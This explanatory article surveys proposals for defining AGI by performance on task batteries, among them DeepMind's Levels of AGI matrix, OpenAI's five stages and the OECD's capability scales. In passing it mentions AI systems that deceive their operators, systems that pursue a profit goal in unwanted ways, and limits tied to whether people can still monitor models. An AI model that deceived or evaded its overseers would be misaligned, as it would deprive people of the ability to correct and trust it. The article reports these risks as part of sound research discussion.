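# Defining levels of AGI by performance on sets of tasks

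## What it means to define AGI by a set of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, rather than at one job, such as playing chess. Companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and some researchers treat it as the point where extreme risks begin, but they do not agree on what would count as reaching it. Some proposals try to settle the question by testing a system on a wide range of tasks and comparing its results with people's, to judge whether it is AGI or how far it has progressed toward it. A task battery is a set of tasks that testers give together and whose results they combine into one verdict or one profile.

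People who agree on what AI systems can do often still disagree about whether those systems are AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the models do not. They accept that the models score highly on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), are fluent across subjects and have even correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but they hold that none of this amounts to general intelligence.

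Much the same thing happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president spoke of an "AGI era". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test) and 99.9% with another. With the second, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. More puzzles would not have settled whether it is, because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, the executives who announced AGI that month had named no definition, test or threshold for it.

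### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which deals mostly with arms races between states that can manufacture at the molecular scale. It discusses AGI as a second technology that could automate weapons production. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The examples include managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence that their application does not require. This first definition was therefore already based partly on tasks, though these were industrial and military. *Measuring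 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.

The term entered AI research separately. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by Ben Goertzel, recounts how Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at and beyond the human level, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email to friends. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while DeepMind papers co-written by Legg give 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel also conceded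 that "general" overstates things, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Burnell and colleagues quote the book's description of AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Nobody could test a machine against this description, because it doesn't define how much self-understanding is reasonable or how many problems make a variety.

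In *Position*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) report Legg's definition of AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks, excluding physical work, that people can typically do. They note that this definition leaves open two questions, "what tasks?" and "which people?"

Small changes of wording make these gaps wider or narrower. Chen and colleagues start from a definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by a commenter in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The tasks people can typically do are fairly modest, such as following a story, planning a trip or checking a bill. But "a human can do" might cover anything that any one human can do, from simultaneous interpreting to proving theorems, and no living person would pass that test. Chen and colleagues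 do not intend this broader reading. According to Erika Johnson, who summarised their argument for the University of California, they reject universal mastery as a condition because no individual has it. Their wording still allows the broader reading, so a tester has to know which is meant.

### Operational definitions and constructs

Legg's formula lacks a procedure. An operational definition supplies one by defining a term through the steps used to check whether it applies. For example, "competent driver" is vague, and an examiner cannot see competence directly, so the licensing authority uses a driving test. The candidate drives on public roads for a set time, parks, and pulls out into traffic, and must commit no serious faults and at most a few minor ones. Anyone who passes is legally a competent driver.

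In this example, the construct, or the unobserved property that the test is meant to measure, is competence at driving. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the test's results as measures of that property. If people who pass on their first attempt later have fewer crashes than people who pass on their fifth, that is evidence of the test's validity. The case for validity is weaker if learners can pass by rehearsing the few routes that their local test centre uses, because some passes then reflect memory of those routes. A test can be perfectly consistent, with every examiner giving the same candidate the same mark, and still measure the wrong property.

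AI systems can also be trained for a particular test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that developers train systems on the benchmarks or on synthetic data much like them. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their own method, since a task may fail to isolate the ability it is meant to measure, and the answers may have been in a system's training data. They therefore want private tasks that are new to every system. Morris and colleagues add that tests psychologists devised for people may lack construct validity for computers, so researchers must check them before using them.

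A licensing authority can check its driving test against crash records, but nobody has an equivalent record for general intelligence, and people dispute the construct itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected to the claims about Astra on the grounds that no definition or construct is stable enough to judge the model against.

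A proposer can use a set of tasks to define AGI in two ways. One is to stipulate that "AGI" simply means passing the tasks. Validity is then no longer a problem, but a pass gives no grounds for concluding that the system can do anything else. The other is to treat a pass as evidence of a wider ability, in which case the proposer must explain what that ability is and why these tasks reveal it. Most proposers seem to want the clarity of the first approach while still drawing conclusions about wider ability. Morris and colleagues, for instance, would count a system as general "for practical purposes" if it passed most of a large and growing set of tasks, because any failures still undiscovered by then would be too unusual to matter. This is an inference about what the system can do beyond the tasks, and it is reasonable only if the set covers a wide enough range.

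### Four choices

A battery definition, like the driving test, requires its writer to choose the tasks, the people to compare with, the standard for each task and the rule for combining results.

The tasks used to define self-driving include parking but usually not driving in snow. Defining AGI by a set of tasks likewise requires deciding whether to test social understanding as well as mathematics, and whether to include physical work at all.

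The reference population is the group of people whose results are the standard for comparison. Licensing authorities design driving tests with ordinary motorists in mind, and a test based on racing drivers would be very different. A set of tasks for defining AGI could use all adults, adults with a certain level of education, or only people who already have the skill being tested.

The standard for each task is how well the system must perform compared with a reference population of people. Many proposals use a percentile, which is the share of that population that the system outperforms.

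The aggregation rule turns many results into one score or level. Driving examiners use two rules at once, failing a candidate for too many minor faults or for a single serious one. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage count success on at least eight of the ten tasks in their test as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society lists their test among the proposals for AGI.

With percentiles the whole definition fits on a line. Let *T* be the set of tasks and *P* the reference population, and let *r*(*t*) be the share of *P* that the system outperforms on task *t*. Choose a standard *s* and a required share of tasks *q*. The system qualifies if

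(number of tasks in *T* with *r*(*t*) ≥ *s*) ÷ (number of tasks in *T*) ≥ *q*.

Suppose a battery has ten tasks, and a system outperforms 70% of adults on eight of them and 20% on the other two. If AGI requires outperforming at least *s* = 50% of adults on at least *q* = 80% of the tasks, the system qualifies, but it fails if *q* is raised to 100%. If *q* stays at 80% but the system is compared only with people who do each task for a living, it may fall below the median on most of the eight tasks and so not qualify. If it is compared with all adults and the two weak tasks are removed from the battery, it qualifies at any value of *q*. Two people who accept all the results can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI without either being mistaken, as long as neither has stated which thresholds, comparison group and tasks they are using.

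### Definitions of other kinds

Some of the disagreement comes from people who would not define AGI by a set of tasks at all. The best-known alternative defines it by what goes on inside the machine. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because Searle had given it this meaning. Morris and colleagues set such definitions aside because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. They define AGI by capabilities instead, and note that today's language models perform well without learning as humans do.

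The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, gives the classic objection to defining AGI by a set of tasks. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible typed input, could handle any task at a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Chen and colleagues say that we also judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. Maudlin answers that our evidence about those people includes knowing that they have human brains and are not cheating with a phone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support Maudlin's side with an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but the models relied on different criteria and stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people hesitated.

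Maudlin's imaginary table is a good argument against the claim that "intelligence" means task performance. It is a weaker argument against using task performance to measure capability, because the table would complete the tasks. In a test battery, a system's inner workings matter mainly because they affect how well the results predict its performance on other tasks. A tester sees a few hundred tasks and draws a conclusion about all the others, but a system that reaches human answers by an inhuman route may differ from people on the tasks nobody tried. Morris and colleagues recommend that testers keep adding new tasks, which partly addresses this problem.

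OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues say the strengths of this definition are that it focuses on performance and can be measured in money. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it. A machine able to do a lawyer's job would earn nothing where the law forbids it to practise. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and whatever societies choose to reward. If so, a change in wages could change whether a system counts as AGI. The charter also doesn't specify which humans it means or how much work counts as "most", so it has the same gaps as Legg's formula in addition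 to the problems with economic value.

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the model for definitions by a single test. A judge exchanges typed messages and has to tell whether a human or a machine is replying. According to Erika Johnson, researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans to be. Chen and colleagues treat this level of conversation as the lowest of several tiers of evidence. Morris and colleagues think the test mostly shows how easy people are to fool. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, a harder test, measures one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for the whole.

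A battery addresses that worry by covering a broad range of tasks, but its designers must then combine the results. Besides the two DeepMind frameworks, there are three main proposals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposes an "AGI score" based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities. OpenAI uses five stages to describe its progress, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a set of capability scales. OpenAI and the OECD rely more on written descriptions than on scores, so their schemes leave some of the four choices implicit.

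| Framework | Tasks | Reference population | Standard for each task | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Wide range of non-physical tasks; no fixed list | Adults who have the relevant skill, for most levels | Percentile, rising with the level | "Most" tasks; exact share open |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Tests of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | Well-educated adults | Proficiency of such an adult | Weighted sum from 0 to 100%; 100% means AGI |
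| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Private tasks for ten mental faculties | Representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Share of the sample that the system outperforms | Separate result for each faculty; no single total |
| OpenAI's five stages | No list; a short description of each stage | None specified | Fit with the description | One stage for the whole system |
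| OECD's scales | Nine areas of human ability | Human ability in general; no sample | Fit with the written description of a level | Separate level on each scale; no single total |

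## The Levels of AGI matrix: performance and generality

Morris and colleagues posted Levels of AGI in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They grade systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does to a given standard. A chess program that beats every living player has very high performance and almost no generality. The chatbots of 2023 could attempt nearly any task people gave them, but did many badly. A yes-or-no definition of AGI may exclude both kinds of system without showing how they differ.

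### Six principles from nine definitions

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI to work out what a definition should contain. Five have come up already: Turing's imitation game, Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's comparison with the brain, Legg's cognitive tasks and OpenAI's economically valuable work. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Gary Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a person's, and in 2022 proposed five tests of it, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, preferred the term "artificial capable intelligence" and proposed testing for it by giving a system $100,000 to turn into $1 million within several months. The ninth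 definition came from *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the best language models of 2023 were already AGI.

The first principle is to define AGI by capabilities rather than by the processes behind them. This rules out Searle's definition and Gubrud's, which partly requires the complexity of a brain. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. They allow that later definitions might include measures of process if researchers get better at understanding the inner workings of neural networks.

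"Levels of AGI" also says that a definition should require both generality and performance. Most of the nine definitions it reviews require both to some degree, but it treats Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's as requiring only generality.

The tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive, and need not be physical. Legg's definition already left out physical work, whereas Marcus's kitchen test would need a robot. For Morris and colleagues, physical skill widens a system's generality but isn't a condition of AGI, partly because machines' physical abilities seemed to lag behind their other abilities. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help, and both Shanahan and Marcus had stressed learning or flexibility. These tasks are required because nobody can train a system in advance for every use that people will find for it, so a system that can't learn will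 eventually meet a task it can't do.

The fourth principle in "Levels of AGI" responds to OpenAI's definition, which depends on deployment. The paper argues that showing a system can do the tasks should be enough. Requiring its release would make a technical judgement depend on legal and social obstacles, and might mean releasing an unsafe system in order to measure it.

The fifth principle is ecological validity, which means that a test's tasks resemble things people do and value outside the test. Morris and colleagues like Suleyman's test because it is a long, complex task in the real world, but they dislike its single goal, since a machine that aims only at profit may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. People value friendship and art as well as money, so testers may have to give up some benchmarks that a computer can mark automatically.

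Last, Morris and colleagues want a definition to mark stages on the path to AGI. Their model is the standard set of levels for driving automation, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars. Stages let policymakers identify which risks arise when. Widespread job losses, for example, become likely around what they call Expert AGI, while systems that deceive their operators are mainly a concern at higher levels. Stages can also accommodate rival definitions of AGI. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the first level, Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman's at the second, and OpenAI's at the fourth.

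### The matrix

Crossing performance with generality gives the matrix below, with examples that Morris and colleagues chose.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
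| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
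| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; not yet achieved |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and many accounts still use that name. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill. A system's English writing is Competent if it beats that of half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 uses an unskilled human for comparison instead. This change in reference population between levels 1 and 2 is one of several difficulties with percentiles.

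AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It is at the top of the narrow column because it does this one task better than the world's leading scientists. The cell beside it in the general column is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

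Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate, and no one tested each system against a sample of skilled adults. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and keep it below Exceptional because it garbled text and drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. But the Expert standard is the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, which is much harder to meet than drawing better than most people. Morris and colleagues also say that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users struggled to write the prompts that got the best out of it. They therefore want benchmarks to approximate performance in ordinary use. This is compatible with their fourth principle, because testers can imitate ordinary use without a public release.

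Although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, their matrix has only two columns for it. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, yet the matrix classes both as "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale has six grades, numbered from 0: no ability in any domain, mastery of one task, mastery of a family of related tasks such as board games, mastery of several different domains, mastery of most human cognitive domains, and mastery of all of them. They put AlphaGo at grade 1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at grade 3. On their descriptions AlphaZero would presumably be at grade 2, but the matrix doesn't distinguish between grades 1 and 2.

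### One level from mixed results

A real system is good at some tasks and poor at others, so it belongs in several rows at once. Morris and colleagues give it the highest level that it reaches on most tasks. Let ℓ(*t*) be the level that the system reaches on task *t*, and let *q* again be the required share of tasks. The system's general level is the largest *L* for which

(number of tasks with ℓ(*t*) ≥ *L*) ÷ (number of tasks) ≥ *q*.

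Suppose a tester gives a system 20 tasks. It is Superhuman on two, Exceptional on three, Expert on four, Competent on six and Emerging on the other five. It is therefore at least Exceptional on five tasks (25%), at least Expert on nine (45%), at least Competent on 15 (75%) and at least Emerging on all 20. If "most" means more than half, the system is a Competent AGI. If "most" means 90%, it is an Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023, even though no human can match it on two of the tasks. Under the 90% rule, it would become Competent only by reaching that level on at least three of its five weakest tasks, however much it improved on the others.

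Morris and colleagues graded chatbots in this way, but by judgement rather than by counting tasks. In September 2023 they thought that models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. Because a single label doesn't show this variation, they would like developers to publish the full mix of levels in each model's documentation. The mix also matters for safety, since a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be dangerous even if its overall level is low.

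### Refusing a level and granting one

Denying that a system has reached a level is much easier than establishing that it has. Morris and colleagues write that a critic need only identify "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". But nobody can list every task that a general system might do, and however many tests the system has passed, it could still fail the next one. Morris and colleagues therefore settle for success on most of a growing set of tasks, which they call a "living benchmark".

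A system can fail some tasks and still reach a level, because the rule requires success only on most tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent too and no individual does everything well. With a pass mark of 90%, a critic would need to find failures on more than a tenth of the tasks. One failure would be decisive only if that task were compulsory, and they leave open whether any tasks, such as learning new skills, should be. Toby Walsh may have had a stricter standard in mind, under which a single ordinary failure is enough, when he told Information Age after the release of GPT-6 Astra that he expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

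"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, list of tasks or pass mark, on the grounds that developing a benchmark is very complex and needs people from other organisations and disciplines. It also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. The set of tests it describes would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding and creativity, and include some open-ended tasks that human judges might have to mark. The paper leans towards also testing dangerous skills, such as deception, in a sealed-off setting.

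Until someone builds that battery, the matrix is more a vocabulary than a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the framework with making generality explicit and being precise about the role of autonomy. It gives only partial marks elsewhere, because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks.

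### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI, but Morris and colleagues grade it separately, from 0 to 5, by how people and the system share the work. At level 0, people do everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI is in turn a tool for minor sub-tasks, a consultant that acts when called on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while people guide it, and an agent that works on its own. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but designers can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become feasible at around Exceptional AGI. Some developers have used autonomous AI sooner. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand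 security flaws in the Linux kernel. But level 5 also requires a system to stay aligned with people's aims without constant oversight and to consult them when appropriate.

### Whether generality is enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in October 2023 that AI had already taken the important step, which was to become general. Earlier AI systems did only the task, or fixed set of tasks, that engineers had trained them to do. The new language models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and, in some cases, handle images and sound. They could also take on an unfamiliar task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The argument depends mostly on this last ability, because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe.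 The essay compares the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was far slower and less reliable than today's machines but was already general-purpose.

Morris and colleagues reply that AGI requires performance as well as generality. They don't yet count a model as AGI if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. A definition with no performance requirement would admit a program that answers every question at random, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't want that. They claim that the models could perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, put into words and score. They also admit that the same models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Both sides treat intelligence as a matter of degree on several dimensions, and they were looking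 at the same chatbots. They differ over how well a system must perform before it counts as AGI without a qualifier, and the label "Emerging AGI" is already a partial concession to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

According to MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas still holds that language models are truly intelligent rather than imitating intelligence. Yet *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says AGI may still be on its way, in the form of societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This is slightly at odds with the title of the 2023 essay.

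### Where current systems stand

The 2025 revision of *Levels of AGI* does not rate the models of 2025. Its rating of chatbots is still dated September 2023, and the newest general system in its table is Gemini, which Google announced that December. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the systems of about 2024 reach only Emerging AGI on this scheme. Benjamin Todd applied the levels in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from the time of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and came to the same answer. The models of early 2026 were already superhuman at reading and recalling text, but Todd thought they were worse than almost all people at several other things, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, navigating simple websites, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and learning from experience over more than about a week.

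Part of that list is out of date. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, although managing a contractor is a different kind of long task. Mathematics, one of the weaknesses that kept the 2023 chatbots at level 1, is now a strength. Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. None of these figures can be converted into a level, because the percentage of problems a system solves doesn't show what percentage of skilled adults it beats.

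The nearest thing to an official placement comes from Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Allan Dafoe, two of the people behind the Levels. They use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". The report first appeared in June 2026, but its present text refers to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September, so the phrase was kept in a later revision. They don't say which tasks they have in mind. They also describe the Competent level as median *human* performance, leaving out the word "skilled", and that would make the level much easier to reach. Legg's forecast, in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, uses a similar standard, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave even odds that such an agent would arrive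 by 2028, which implies that Legg didn't think it had arrived yet.

In 2023 DeepMind's researchers complained that language models were general but not good enough, and in 2026 they complain that the models perform very well on too narrow a range of tasks. These are the same complaint, because generality in the matrix means the range of tasks on which a system reaches the standard. To settle whether today's models have passed the Competent level, researchers would need a list of tasks and results from skilled adults on each of them. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Dafoe and Legg, call the Levels a "first step". In March 2026 they judged that existing benchmarks were not sufficient to evaluate AI systems' cognitive abilities reliably, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They illustrated their own method with hypothetical systems.

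## Stages defined by description: OpenAI's five stages and the OECD's scales

Rating a system by percentile requires tasks and human results on them, which nobody has for many abilities. OpenAI and the OECD instead describe each stage in words, and somebody judges whether a system fits the description. OpenAI wrote a few words per stage for its staff, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, wrote a book for policymakers.

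### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its stages to employees at a company meeting in July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them that week. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as worded in a document that Bloomberg reproduced. Other accounts from that year describe three of the stages more strictly.

| Stage | Wording in the document | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
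| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | None |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can act for a user for several days |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Systems capable of new scientific discoveries |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

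*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) gives the stricter account of reasoners, and The Edge Singapore and Quartz give the stricter account of agents. The stricter account of innovators comes from Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, which summarises remarks by OpenAI's chief executive.

A system can meet one wording but not the other. A chatbot that looks something up on the web has taken an action, but it may be far from able to work alone for several days. The word "agent" doesn't resolve the difference, because researchers use it for very different systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found it applied to programs that only call a tool, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, and programs that adapt their behaviour over time.

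In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. That September the company released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Two weeks later Altman went through the same five stages and, according to Maginative, described reasoners, the second stage, as emerging with o1. He also called o1 the "GPT-2 stage" of a new kind of AI, referring to an early and fairly weak language model, so he was claiming that OpenAI had entered stage 2, not that it had finished it.

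According to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of an interview that July, Altman has since divided AI products into three waves: chatbots, coding agents, and persistent agents that work on their own for long periods, like an AI employee. The third wave was still to come. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity can be computed without interpreting a phrase like "human-level", but it doesn't show which jobs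 a model can do. The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, which is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The five stages do not mention AGI. Goldman asked whether OpenAI would announce it at level 5, at level 4 if an AI helped to invent a cure for cancer, or at a further level not yet listed. The answer mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI systems.

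### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, each covering a broad human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. On the language scale, a level 1 system does keyword search, and a level 3 system reliably interprets meaning correctly. A level 5 system recognises tone and humour, learns a new language from a small amount of data and keeps learning indefinitely.

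Ideally, each scale would be based on tests whose results can be compared between people and machines, but the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that many areas have no such tests. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists therefore combined the available evidence with their own judgement, and 25 other researchers reviewed the result in late 2024.

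The experts relied on judgement much more for some scales than for others. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. About half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. In both exercises, they found that the highest robust performance was at level 3. For knowledge, learning and memory, they inferred what systems could do mainly from how the systems were designed.

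| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Leading systems and their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models, which invented facts and reasoned poorly |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, with no body or identity; Sony's robot dog AIBO, with weaker problem-solving |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs, superhuman only in narrow areas |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, surprising but without aims of its own |
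| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models, which struggled to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models, which could not learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems that coped with modest changes of lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

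No single system had this profile. The experts put language models at only level 1 for problem solving and level 2 for creativity, and AlphaZero, which topped the creativity scale, can't hold a conversation. This is a problem for the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on every scale could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Each rating is based on the best AI in that field, so nine specialised systems could together meet the benchmark without any of them being general. The benchmark would also need to require that a single system reach level 5 on all nine scales.

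Even then, few people would pass, because level 4 on the creativity scale matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. The sample tasks for level 5 include writing an internationally bestselling autobiography. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make the comparison more consistent or at least deliberate.

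The levels are of little use for judging how far AI has to go. All nine ratings are 2 or 3 largely because the experts put what AI could already do in the lower levels and what it couldn't in the upper ones, so level 3 doesn't mean three-fifths of the way to human ability. The OECD also gives two different rules for awarding a level. Its overview requires AI to match "most aspects" of the description, while its chapter on method says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. Language models got a 3 for language under the looser rule, even though they invent facts.

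These ratings are now two years old. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left the reasoning models o3 and R1 to the next edition, with an update planned for early 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed two priorities for 2026: keeping the indicators current and linking them to jobs. Work on the link to jobs has produced *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper that compares AI's levels with what each occupation requires. It finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. In June 2026 the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented this measure but no revised ratings.

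### Do the stages come in a fixed order?

A numbered stage normally implies all the stages below it, so people who hear that a system is at stage 4 will assume that it can also converse, solve problems and act for days at a time. Psychologists call this a Guttman scale, on which anyone who passes one item also passes every easier one. If a system can either meet or not meet each of five stages, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and only six of them fit a Guttman scale (no stages, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five).

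Some of the other 26 already exist. The protein program AlphaFold surely aids invention, but it has no conversational language. A defender of the stages can reply that they are meant for general systems built on language models. The order has some logic for those systems, since a system must understand instructions before it can follow them and must reason before it can act sensibly. This defense is weaker for the step from agents to innovators, because proving a theorem takes long chains of reasoning but doesn't require an agent's skills in using websites or dealing with customers.

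OpenAI's five descriptions don't specify how to assign a level to a system that skips a stage. Suppose a system proves important new theorems but can't be trusted to handle a week of expense claims, so it meets stages 1, 2 and 4 but not 3. If its level is the highest stage it meets, it is an innovator. If its level is the highest stage it reaches without a gap, it is only a reasoner, at the same level as a model that has never discovered anything.

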